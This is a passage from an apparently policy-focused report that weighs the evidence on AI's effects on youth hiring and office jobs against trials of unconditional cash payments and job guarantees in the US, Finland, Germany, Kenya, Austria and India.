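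Departures of young workers also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. If an exposed occupation used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a month, it would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a loss of five workers a month. The drop in hiring therefore has a small effect on the number of jobs but a large one on people trying to get in.

Bergeaud and colleagues also come closest to finding no effect. They find that firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This is encouraging, but the comparison could miss jobs lost at competing firms, as with robots in the Netherlands. It may also be too early to see much effect. In a separate study for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, but mainly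 in support functions.

The Canadian results give the least support to the idea that AI caused the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada used household surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the monthly hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI could most easily take over. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs most exposed to it.

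Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have been correcting for hiring too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, adds that American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

The Bank of Canada is gloomier about the period since 2019. It finds that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, although workers there are no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs. Both findings could be right. If an occupation with 1,000 workers keeps hiring 30 people a month, its hiring rate stays at 3%. But if the number of people seeking those jobs doubles from 100 to 200, each person's monthly chance of being hired falls from 30% to 15%.

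### Why these records cannot reveal permanent joblessness

Payroll records count jobs, so the ADP data can't show whether a 23-year-old who wasn't hired by any firm in the sample is working for a small business, driving a van, studying for a master's degree or sitting at home. National surveys can distinguish these situations, but they include too few young people in each occupation to give precise answers.

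The time span is also too short to measure lasting harm. Feigenbaum and Gross could measure it for telephone operators because they found the same women in the census ten years later. Nobody will be able to do that for the first graduates of the ChatGPT era until the 2030s. The French finance ministry's economics department, DG Trésor, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, so announcements of "AI layoffs" are poor evidence of that effect.

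The early shift in hiring still matters for the choice of remedy. Unemployment benefits usually require previous work, and programmes for displaced workers serve people who have lost a job. A graduate who never gets a first job may qualify for neither, but would receive a basic income.

### Offices before warehouses and hotels

Current AI has first affected office and entry-level professional work, not the menial work with which the argument for a basic income begins. A study of 923 occupations, described in the South African trade publication Channelwise, finds that AI could automate more than a quarter of the work in management and administration, law and finance, engineering and IT, and the creative professions, but less than 10% in face-to-face services, craft work and industrial production. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that accounting,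 administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed in France, and that women hold 63% of the most exposed jobs.

Office work and menial work overlap. Call-centre staff, bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists do routine work that often needs little formal training, and language models can do many of their tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Employment in these occupations grew overall but fell in those most exposed to AI, and the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. Experience may therefore protect these workers less than it protects graduates. The argument's first step may already be coming true for workers such as receptionists.

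These studies provide little evidence about cleaners or warehouse pickers. The ADP study's main measure of exposure is based on what language models can do, not what robots can do, so picking would still count as a job with little exposure even if robots replaced every picker in a warehouse. Young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, so AI has not prevented hiring there so far, but this does not mean those jobs are safe from machines.

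Evidence about machines in physical and service work is mixed. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) notes that many trials of AI at drive-through restaurants have failed and that reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. He reports that even people who expect AI to destroy many jobs think construction and food service workers will be safe for the immediate future, though they are less confident about truck drivers. Progress in robotics could quickly change this outlook.

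Rainey reports that in November 2026 American employment fell by 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transportation and warehousing and 6,000 in retail, all sectors with many menial jobs. Manufacturing, where robots had earlier eliminated many jobs in some towns, gained 13,000, partly because of investment in AI. A single month's figures cannot show whether machines, weak spending or something else caused the losses. The claim that machines will take over menial work therefore still rests more on forecasts about robots than on employment data.

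Office automation could affect menial workers indirectly before robots do. Graduates who cannot find office jobs may apply to shops, cafés and warehouses, and employers may prefer them to applicants with less schooling. This would be a version of the crowding that Korinek and Juelfs describe.

### What firms and experts expect

Firms differ in how they expect AI to affect their own staff numbers. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms between late February and early April 2026 and found that they expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a May 2026 note on a survey of euro-area firms, Banque de France (2026) reports that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This does not show that AI creates the jobs, because successful firms may be both quicker to adopt AI and more likely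 to expand.

Outside experts disagree far more. Dario Amodei predicted in spring 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjust. In a labour force of 1,000 people with 40 unemployed, Goldman's forecast means about five more unemployed, and Amodei's means 60 to 160 more. Except in the Great Depression, American unemployment has never stayed above 10% for long. Amodei's period runs until 2030, but unemployment would have to rise to two and a half times its present rate to reach the bottom of his range.

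Most economists' forecasts are closer to Goldman Sachs's. Tawil cites a recent survey in which academic economists, on average, expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically different economic outcomes. BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026) reports that economists at TD, a Canadian bank, also expect gradual change. Industry experts are more worried. Transformer describes a survey of several hundred of them in which 75% expected white-collar job growth to slow or turn negative by 2030, though that figure may include experts who expect the number of white-collar jobs to keep growing.

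Economists who expect little change point out that earlier predictions of mass unemployment were wrong, and they often model AI as a single shock, like electricity. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which tests AI systems, objects that AI keeps improving and that nobody knows where it will stop.

Unemployment could rise by only half a point, as Goldman Sachs expects, while many more people live without wages, because discouraged workers who leave the labour force aren't counted as unemployed. Forecasts of the employment rate would be more useful for judging whether a basic income is necessary.

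### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the main views into three groups, which disagree mostly about how quickly employers will be able to use AI and how many new jobs will follow. The group he calls the alarmed expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. The patient expect the same kind of change to take several decades. The excited expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

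People alarmed about AI have strong evidence of what it can do. In GDPval, a test by OpenAI, experts compare the work of AI and professionals on tasks that take a person seven hours on average. They rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than the professional's 83% of the time. People who are less worried cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026, the best system completed only about 4% of these to a professional standard. Newer models are much more capable, so that low score is less reassuring now. Neither test provides much evidence about whether machines can do physical work, such as changing a hotel bed.

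Those who urge patience also have arguments that do not depend on the limits of current models. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise themselves around electricity. If an AI system is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may still have to check everything. Slow reorganisation and the need for checking would delay job losses and give people time to retire or retrain, but would not prevent the losses.

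The objection that human wants are unlimited comes from the excited group. Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil includes in this group, holds that technology never destroys jobs overall. Others in the group, including David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think that new jobs could outnumber the lost ones, but only if firms and governments use AI in ways that make workers more valuable. Brynjolfsson also led the study that found the gap among young workers. That finding is compatible with his view, since a fall in hiring in some occupations does not rule out growth elsewhere.

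If the alarmed are right, the gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and firms should begin to dismiss people as well as hire fewer. If the patient are right, the gap should grow slowly and most occupations should be unaffected for years. If the excited are right, young people who can no longer get jobs in the exposed occupations should find work in others, as girls who would have become telephone operators did in typing and secretarial work. This had happened only in part by June 2026, when total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample was about 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 was 11% higher.

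## Trials of unconditional cash payments

Trials of cash payments give some idea of what people shut out of work would do with a basic income and whether it would help them find a job. They are also the best evidence on the common objection that people who get money for nothing stop working.

Researchers assign people by lottery either to a group that gets the money or to a control group that gets nothing or a token sum. Because the assignment is random, the money probably caused any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance.

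### The OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed trial in a rich country was motivated partly by Sam Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation. Separate research grants paid for the design and analysis.

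*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which two non-profit organisations, one around Dallas and one around Chicago, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. The average household income was about $29,900 a year. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 participants received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The payments had no conditions and did not shrink as earnings rose, so they worked like a basic income for recipients, although the scheme was not universal.

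Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, and nobody knew at that stage who would get the larger sum. The researchers surveyed them repeatedly, had them record how they spent their days on a phone app, and checked their answers against the earnings that employers report to the state. After two and a half years, 96% still responded to the main survey.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the $1,000 |
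|---|---|---|
| Share in work (state records and surveys combined) | 63% | Down 4.1 points |
| Participant's weekly hours | 30.3 | Down 1.3 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | Down 2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | About $33,500 | Down $1,800 |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | Up 0.8 months |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | Up $284 |

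The payments reduced work, but not by much. About 59% of people in the group with the larger payment had a job, compared with 63% of the control group. The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state records alone, though the state records leave out gig work and most self-employment. Mureithi, writing for BIEN, says the result challenges claims that payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That's fair, but participants' partners also worked less, and the figure for participants alone doesn't include this.

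Vivalt and colleagues estimate that households earned about 28 cents less for every extra dollar they received. The extra payment was $950 a month, so a typical household had roughly $270 less in other income each month and ended up about $680 better off.

Most of the fall came from people having no job rather than working fewer hours. Low-paid jobs rarely let workers choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of those in work wanted either more hours or fewer. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

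### Better jobs, health and spending

Supporters of cash payments often argue that people with money to fall back on can hold out for a better job, train, or start a business. This matters for the argument from automation because a displaced worker usually needs to change occupation. Vivalt and colleagues looked for such gains and found almost none. They asked employed participants 35 main questions about job quality, covering topics from benefits and training to cancelled shifts. Quality did not improve, and hourly wages were 13 cents lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

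Participants who received the larger payment were more likely to be looking for work, but they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs over three months than the control group, which applied for 5.5. They showed more interest in starting a business but did not clearly start more businesses. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, though the difference was too small to be sure of. The money did not significantly reduce the barriers to employment that participants reported, such as transport or childcare. Economists whom the researchers asked to predict the results were about right on the fall in work, but on average they expected higher wages and more education than the trial found.

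Reported spending rose by $284 a month, or 30% of the extra money, with nearly half of the increase going to everyday goods and services such as food, clothes and transport. But people forget purchases when they answer surveys, and participants saved little, so they probably spent between 60% and 75% of the extra money. After three years of payments, they had no clear gain in net worth.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the payments led to large improvements in stress and food security, but these soon faded. Participants used hospitals and emergency departments more, and their medical spending rose by about $20 a month. Physical health did not improve measurably, even in blood tests. Mental health and satisfaction with life improved in the first year but were back at the control group's level by the second, so a one-year trial would have shown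 much better results.

Recipients were also more likely to report a disability, at 4.2 percentage points above the control group's 31%. They may have seen doctors who diagnosed existing problems, or they may have found illness an easier explanation for being out of work. The difference had faded by the end of the trial.

The payments had smaller effects on families. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in who made decisions or did the housework. Some signs of partner violence declined, mainly for women, but there were too few reports to be confident in this result.

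### After the last payment

The effects on work grew during the trial, then narrowed near the end, when participants stepped up their job search. After October 2023, the employment gap in state records was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though it had not closed. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* how they will use online surveys and official records to analyse the period from November 2023 to March 2026. If the gap disappears, three years of cash did no lasting harm to participants' job prospects overall. If it persists, some people will have lost experience or contacts that they found hard to regain, which is the greater worry for workers whose occupations are already shrinking.

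### Finland's trial with unemployed people

Only 58% of the OpenResearch participants had a job when they enrolled, according to Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for employment research. Most of the others, however, were young people in places where employers were hiring. Finland's trial involved people more like those the argument is about. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish social insurance agency, Kela, paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58, drawn at random from those receiving its basic unemployment benefit. Many people on this benefit have been out of work for a long time or have never worked long enough to qualify for a higher one.

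The €560 replaced a benefit of about the same size, so participants were hardly richer. But they no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen analysed the results in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022). The change cut the share of full-time pay lost to tax and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. The better reward for working should have drawn people into jobs, while dropping the duty to search might have kept them out. In the first year neither effect was measurable, and participants worked about as many days as the control group.

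In the second year, participants worked about six days more than the control group, which worked 70-odd days. The gain is hard to interpret because in January 2018 the government began cutting benefits for unemployed people who did too little to find work, and this affected the control group more. Participants also reported greater satisfaction with their lives, but fewer than one in three of them answered that survey.

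Finland's result is a problem for both sides of the argument. Unemployed people did not give up on work when the state stopped checking on them, but letting them keep their benefit while working did not bring them back to work either. This suggests that money was not the main obstacle, since an unconditional benefit does not give people the skills, health or nearby employer they lack.

### Germany and Kenya

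Germany's trial paid more and lasted longer, but it enrolled people with little need of financial help. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with a much larger control group. All participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had net incomes of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average, according to results published in 2025. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or take up further education, and they were more satisfied with their lives.

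The German findings on training and job changes are more encouraging than the American ones, but they come from a group of only 122 people. If the money had reduced employment as much as it did in Texas and Illinois, five of them would have stopped working, too few for the researchers to distinguish from chance.

Kenya's trial is the only one of these to pay whole communities for long enough to resemble a permanent scheme. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same daily sum for two years, those in another 71 got a single payment of about $500, and 100 control villages got nothing. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after two years, people in the paid villages worked as much in total as those in the control villages. They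 had moved from working for others to working for themselves, and their villages had more businesses and higher business revenues, mostly outside farming.

Local demand seems to explain part of this. When a whole village gets money, a woman who opens a shop has customers who can pay. An earlier study by Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect directly, after GiveDirectly had paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. Neighbours and businesses that received nothing also gained. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and prices hardly changed.

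This is the closest thing to a test of the idea that people without wages could employ one another if they all had a basic income. It worked in villages where small businesses needed a little capital and a few more customers. An American town after automation would have plenty of capital, and residents might spend their payments on goods that machines make elsewhere. The number of extra jobs would then depend on how much of the money residents spent on one another's services.

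### The 1970s experiments and Alaska's dividend

The US federal government tested a similar policy, the negative income tax, in four experiments between 1968 and 1980. Participants had two reasons to work less, since the payments gave them more money and shrank as they earned more. The economist Philip Robins compared the experiments in 1985 and estimated that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four.

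The OpenResearch participants worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or a little under two full-time weeks a year, which looks much like the response in the experiments fifty years earlier. But Vivalt and colleagues point out serious flaws in those experiments, including errors in the random assignment, uneven dropout and misreported incomes. Their participants got more money if they reported lower earnings, which probably made the fall in work look larger than it was.

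Alaska has come closest to a real basic income in a rich country. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month, which is far too little to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the money led some people to work less, but that residents' spending created enough local jobs to make up for it. A trial with a few thousand recipients scattered over nineteen counties cannot detect this effect of spending on local jobs.

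### Small pilots and the Bay Area payments

Most of what people read about cash payments comes from much smaller programmes. *Right on Time*, a 2026 report from the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots over the past decade. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, covers 122 of the programmes run between 2017 and 2025. Those 122 programmes paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 each, compared with $36,000 for each OpenResearch participant.

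In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. This is reassuring, but small trials are noisy. In a pilot with 100 recipients and 100 controls, where 60% would normally work, the two groups' employment rates can easily differ by seven points by chance. Averaging 30 such results helps only if each pilot was sound and embarrassing results were as likely to be published as the others.

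Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 pilots, but it mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Without a control group, large job gains that would have happened anyway can look like an effect of the cash. In the OpenResearch trial, employment among people who got the $1,000 rose from about 58% at the start to about 72% in the later surveys. It rose even more in the control group, from 59% to 74%, because the country was recovering from the pandemic.

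In a pilot in Brookline, Massachusetts, 53 public housing residents received twelve monthly payments of $750 (Mureithi, 2026, *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month*). In a survey by UpTogether, one of the organisers, everyone who had been behind on rent had caught up. It is plausible that the payments helped, but participants also had coaching from the housing authority, and there was no control group, so it is unclear how many would have caught up anyway.

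The evidence from the Bay Area payments that made news in October 2026 is anecdotal. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviews Eli Tan, one of the New York Times reporters who followed recipients for a year. The recipients got about $1,300 a month from pilot programmes with Google funding. The interview does not name the organisations that ran the programmes or report any measured outcomes. Tan describes a mother in Santa Cruz who took in her mother and sister within three months while enrolled at a community college, and families who could afford a restaurant meal or a birthday at an amusement park. He calls these "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data."

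United Way Bay Area's *UWBA Guaranteed Basic Income Convening* (2026) lists several such schemes in the region, including a baby bonus in San Mateo County and payments by Miracle Messages. One Google-backed programme, It All Adds Up, has a proper control group. According to *Google Gets Behind Guaranteed Income to Relieve Homelessness on Its Home Turf*, it was to pay 225 San Francisco families $1,000 a month for a year and another 225 families $50. Two homelessness charities helped develop it, and New York University's Housing Solutions Lab is evaluating it. All the families were close to losing a rent subsidy, so the trial is mainly meant to test whether they keep their homes, not to replace lost work.

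### Why the findings differ

| Payment | Who received it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for 3 years (Texas and Illinois) | Low-income adults aged 21–40 | Share in work down 4 points |
| €560 a month for 2 years (Finland) | Unemployed people, in place of a benefit | None in year one |
| €1,200 a month for 3 years (Germany) | Single people, mostly in work | No clear change |
| 75 cents a day for up to 12 years (Kenya) | Every adult in a village | Same total, more self-employment |
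| $400 a month for 9 months (Chelsea, Massachusetts) | Low-income residents | No significant change |
| $333 a month for 6 years (four US cities) | Low-income mothers of newborns | No significant change |
| About $1,600 a year, indefinitely (Alaska) | All residents | Share in work unchanged, more part-time |

Larger payments generally reduce work more, presumably because few people can leave a job for $134 a month. The OpenResearch payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. But payment size cannot be the whole explanation, because the German payment was larger still.

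Recipients' circumstances matter at least as much. People on Finland's basic benefit were mostly out of work already, so they had little work to give up. The Germans lived alone and depended on their own salaries, while an American with a working partner could more easily take a break from work. In Texas and Illinois, work fell more among people in their twenties and those without a degree. People who started below the poverty line cut back less, perhaps because they still needed all the income they could get.

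Job opportunities may also affect how much recipients work. Vivalt and colleagues found that the payments reduced work much more in Texas than in Illinois. Jobs grew faster in Texas, and people risk less by quitting when they expect to find another job easily. If this explains the difference, people would be less likely to quit in an economy that was losing jobs than trials held in good times suggest. But Texas also has lower living costs and less generous public benefits, and two states are too few to separate these explanations.

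Participants spent nearly all of the extra $950 a month as they received it, on goods or on time off, even though the payments lasted only three years. Economists often assume that people spread a temporary windfall over their whole lives. In that case, a 30-year-old would have spent only about $95 of it a month, and a lifelong payment would have had a far larger effect. The trial may therefore be a better guide to a permanent basic income than the theory suggests. Some people would still make bigger changes, such as retiring early or not training for a trade, if they knew the money would never stop.

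### What no trial has tested

The trials most relevant to the argument from automation are those that enrolled people without work, but even these match it only loosely. Finland's participants were unemployed for many different reasons. Most American recipients have been low-income workers and parents, few of whom had lost a job to a machine. The OpenResearch trial also excluded people in households receiving disability benefits, to protect those benefits, and so left out some of the people least likely to find new work. A 58-year-old clerk whose occupation is disappearing would be too old for the American and German trials.

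Charities, companies and existing public funds, not the recipients, paid for the schemes. A national basic income would need taxes, which would leave many workers with less than they have now and could change how much they work. Trials that enrol only low-income people do not measure how a manager who pays in more than she gets back would respond, and that response is part of the cost of a scheme.

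Above all, every trial took place in an economy that still had jobs. The participants in Illinois could go back to work when the payments ended, and many began to prepare for it. No experiment can recreate a country where machines do most menial work for less than a person needs to live on. Enrolling people in a depressed town would come closer, but employers elsewhere would still be hiring. Trials can estimate how people respond to cash and how that response varies with their circumstances, but estimates of how mass displacement would affect the same people have to come from theory.

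### Does it matter if people work less?

Whether the fall in work counts against a basic income depends on why people are out of work. Suppose 1,000 adults in a town want a job, the town has 900 jobs, and a legal minimum wage stops pay from falling far enough to create more. A basic income leads 40 workers to quit because they prefer the free time. If 40 of the 100 unemployed people can do those jobs, 900 people are still working, the town produces as much as before, and the number who want work and can't get it falls from 100 to 60.

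In a town with jobs for everyone, the same departures would leave 40 vacancies. The town would produce less, and the remaining workers would pay more tax to support people who could have worked. A trial would show the same result for its participants in either town, because it would count the people who left but not anyone who replaced them. The OpenResearch estimate therefore does not show how much total employment would fall.

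The favourable case depends on unemployed people being able to take over the work that recipients give up. A former receptionist may not be able to replace a lorry driver, and an employer who loses a cleaner might rent a robot instead of hiring another person. In Texas and Illinois, work fell most among young adults without degrees. They need early experience to earn more later, so a few years out of work could reduce their future earnings as well as losing them wages now. Some people also benefit from a job in ways other than pay, which evaluations of job creation examine directly.

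Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices showed how much they value time away from work. That is a good reason not to treat every lost hour of work as waste, but it applies to people who had a job and chose to work less. Someone whom no employer will hire already has free time, and for her the trials are mainly evidence that cash pays bills. The payments did not bring the OpenResearch participants better jobs or bring Finland's unemployed back to work in the first year.

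## Evaluations of job creation and retraining

Unlike cash payments, retraining and job creation aim directly at getting people into work. Retraining can help only if an employer has a vacancy that a trained person could fill. Job creation can help where there are no such vacancies, because it creates them.

In the earlier example of a town where 1,000 adults want work and there are 900 jobs, a course may help one of the 100 unemployed people get a job, but somebody else goes without it, and 100 people are still out of work. If the council hires 50 of them to repair the parks, unemployment falls to 50, provided that private firms don't cut jobs as a result. In a town with 50 vacancies for electricians and no qualified applicants, courses would do as much good as the council's jobs, and probably more cheaply.

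### The job guarantee in Marienthal

The best evidence on a job guarantee in a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a municipality in Lower Austria that includes Marienthal. Most residents of Marienthal lost their jobs when its factory closed in the Great Depression, and Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described the consequences in a 1933 study. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

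Participants began with about eight weeks of training and counselling. Staff then helped them look for an ordinary job, and the employment service covered all the employer's labour costs for the first three months and two-thirds of them for the next nine. Anyone still without a job got one at a new social enterprise, which did carpentry, tailoring, gardening, renovation and childcare. Every job paid at least the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for the occupation, about €1,500 a month in 2020, when the average local wage was €3,308. People could turn a job down without losing their benefits, but everyone who received an offer after the training accepted it.

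Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found work: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 with employers who received the subsidy, and 13 in ordinary jobs without a subsidy. They were hard to place. The 62 who were eligible at the start were about 45 on average, roughly three in ten had a recorded health condition, and they had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years. Werner V., who was 60 and had several degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. The scheme gave him a job documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum.

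Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme so that they could measure its effects, and they made three comparisons:

- **Early and late starters.** They paired the 62 people by age, sex, schooling, health and work history, then chose at random which member of each pair would start four months before the other. In February 2021 the early starters had begun their jobs and the late starters had not.
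- **Gramatneusiedl and a synthetic control.** This is a weighted average of similar towns, chosen so that its unemployment had followed Gramatneusiedl's for the previous ten years. One town, Ebreichsdorf, makes up almost half of it.
- **Participants and unemployed people elsewhere.** They followed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, who would never get a guaranteed job, to see whether the effects lasted.

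| Measure | With a guaranteed job | Without | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work, October 2020 to February 2021 | 53% | 6% | Late starters |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | Late starters |
| Index of the benefits of work (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 | Late starters |
| Days in work over three and a half years | 771 | 216 | Other towns |
| Days in work without a subsidy | 215 | 177 | Other towns |
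| Public spending per person per month | €1,092 | €850 | Other towns |

The index of the benefits of work covers money worries, daily structure, activity, social contact, shared purpose and recognition from others. Participants also rated their wellbeing higher, though anxiety, depression and physical health did not measurably change. The gains in income and in the index were still there a year later. The survey results are based on about 40 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the employment figures come from official records and cover everyone.

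The scheme did less to move people into ordinary work. Participants spent 555 more days in a job than people in the other towns, and 518 of those days were subsidised. Self-employment rose only from 8 days to 17, which Kasy and Lehner report as a doubling.

The main worry about a job guarantee is that it displaces other jobs, for example if the social enterprise's gardeners take work from local gardening firms. In Gramatneusiedl, long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but roughly three in ten of the comparison towns, which had no scheme, did at least as well relative to their own synthetic controls. Kasy and Lehner calculate that they would probably have detected displacement if every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, but they could easily have missed it if one in four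 had.

There was no sign that people stopped looking for work because a guaranteed job awaited them after nine months. In each of the first nine months, unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl moved into jobs at a higher rate than those in the comparison towns.

The extra public spending came to €242 a month per person over the whole period. Until December 2022, while the gap was wider, it was €388, and participants' incomes were €390 higher. Raising their incomes by that much with a cash payment would have cost €390, so on these figures the other benefits of having a job required no extra spending. The extra cost was low partly because Austria pays long-term unemployed people in other towns an average of €723 a month in benefits. In a country that pays them nothing, the state would have to pay the whole wage.

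### India's rural employment guarantee

India's job guarantee is far larger. A 2005 law, known as MGNREGA, promised every rural household at least 100 days a year of unskilled manual work, such as digging ponds and building roads. Unlike a scheme for a hundred people, it is large enough to show how a guarantee can affect private wages.

Critics expect public jobs to take workers away from private employers, but they can raise private employment where one employer sets the wage. Suppose a village has one landowner, and each labourer adds 300 rupees a day to his harvest. Ten people will work for 200 rupees a day and five more only for 250, and he has to pay everyone the same. He makes 1,000 rupees a day with ten workers at 200 and 750 with fifteen at 250, so he hires ten. If the government now offers work at 250, he must match it to keep anyone. Ten workers would then earn him 500 rupees and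 fifteen would earn him 750, so he hires fifteen, and both private pay and private employment rise. If each labourer added only 240 rupees, however, he would lose money at that wage and hire nobody.

The evidence broadly fits the first version of the story. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh, where officials introduced biometric cards to pay workers and chose at random which areas got them first. The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14%, and 86% of their gains came from outside it, through higher private wages and more private work. Because the reform improved an existing scheme, the study cannot show what happens when a guarantee is first introduced. In *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, Clément Imbert and John Papp (2015)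 compared districts that got the guarantee early with those that got it later, and found that casual wages rose by about 5% but public work displaced some private work.

The scheme has often failed to provide the work it guarantees. Puja Dutta, Rinku Murgai and colleagues (2012) found in *Does India's Employment Guarantee Scheme Guarantee Employment?* that only a little over half of the rural households that wanted work from it in 2009–10 got any.

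India replaced the law in December 2025 with VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The government's Press Information Bureau argues that rising incomes and better connections have changed what rural workers need. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary of the bill, *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, the guarantee rises from 100 days of work a year to 125. On paper, a state must still pay an allowance to anyone it cannot give work within 15 days. The news agency IANS (2026), in *VB-G RAM G Act*, reports a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day and an average of 327, up by more than 10%. A household that worked all 125 days at the average rate would earn about 41,000 rupees a year.

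Other changes weaken the promise. The central government used to pay the whole wage bill, but most states must now pay 40% of the cost. The central government also sets an allocation for each state, and the state pays for everything above it. If a household works 100 days at 300 rupees, its state owes 12,000 of the 30,000 rupees in wages while the allocation lasts and all 30,000 once it runs out. A state hit by a sudden loss of jobs would face the largest bill just as its tax revenue fell. The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* reports that at least three states, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand, have formally objected to the new split.

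States must also suspend the works for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farms have enough labour. In the village example, this removes the competing offer when the landowner most needs workers, so he can go back to paying 200 rupees.

### Why a job might do more good than the same money

Supporters of job guarantees say that unemployment harms people in ways that money does not repair. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a 2026 review by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers studies of people who do not work, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners. It concludes that a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient.

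In a Danish study in the review, workers whose plant closed were 79% more likely to die that year than comparable people, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. If two in every thousand would normally have died in the first year, the closure would have raised that to between three and four. Denmark has generous benefits, so a decent income from the state evidently did not prevent all of the harm. It may have prevented some, since another study in the review found that depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures in the United States as in Europe.

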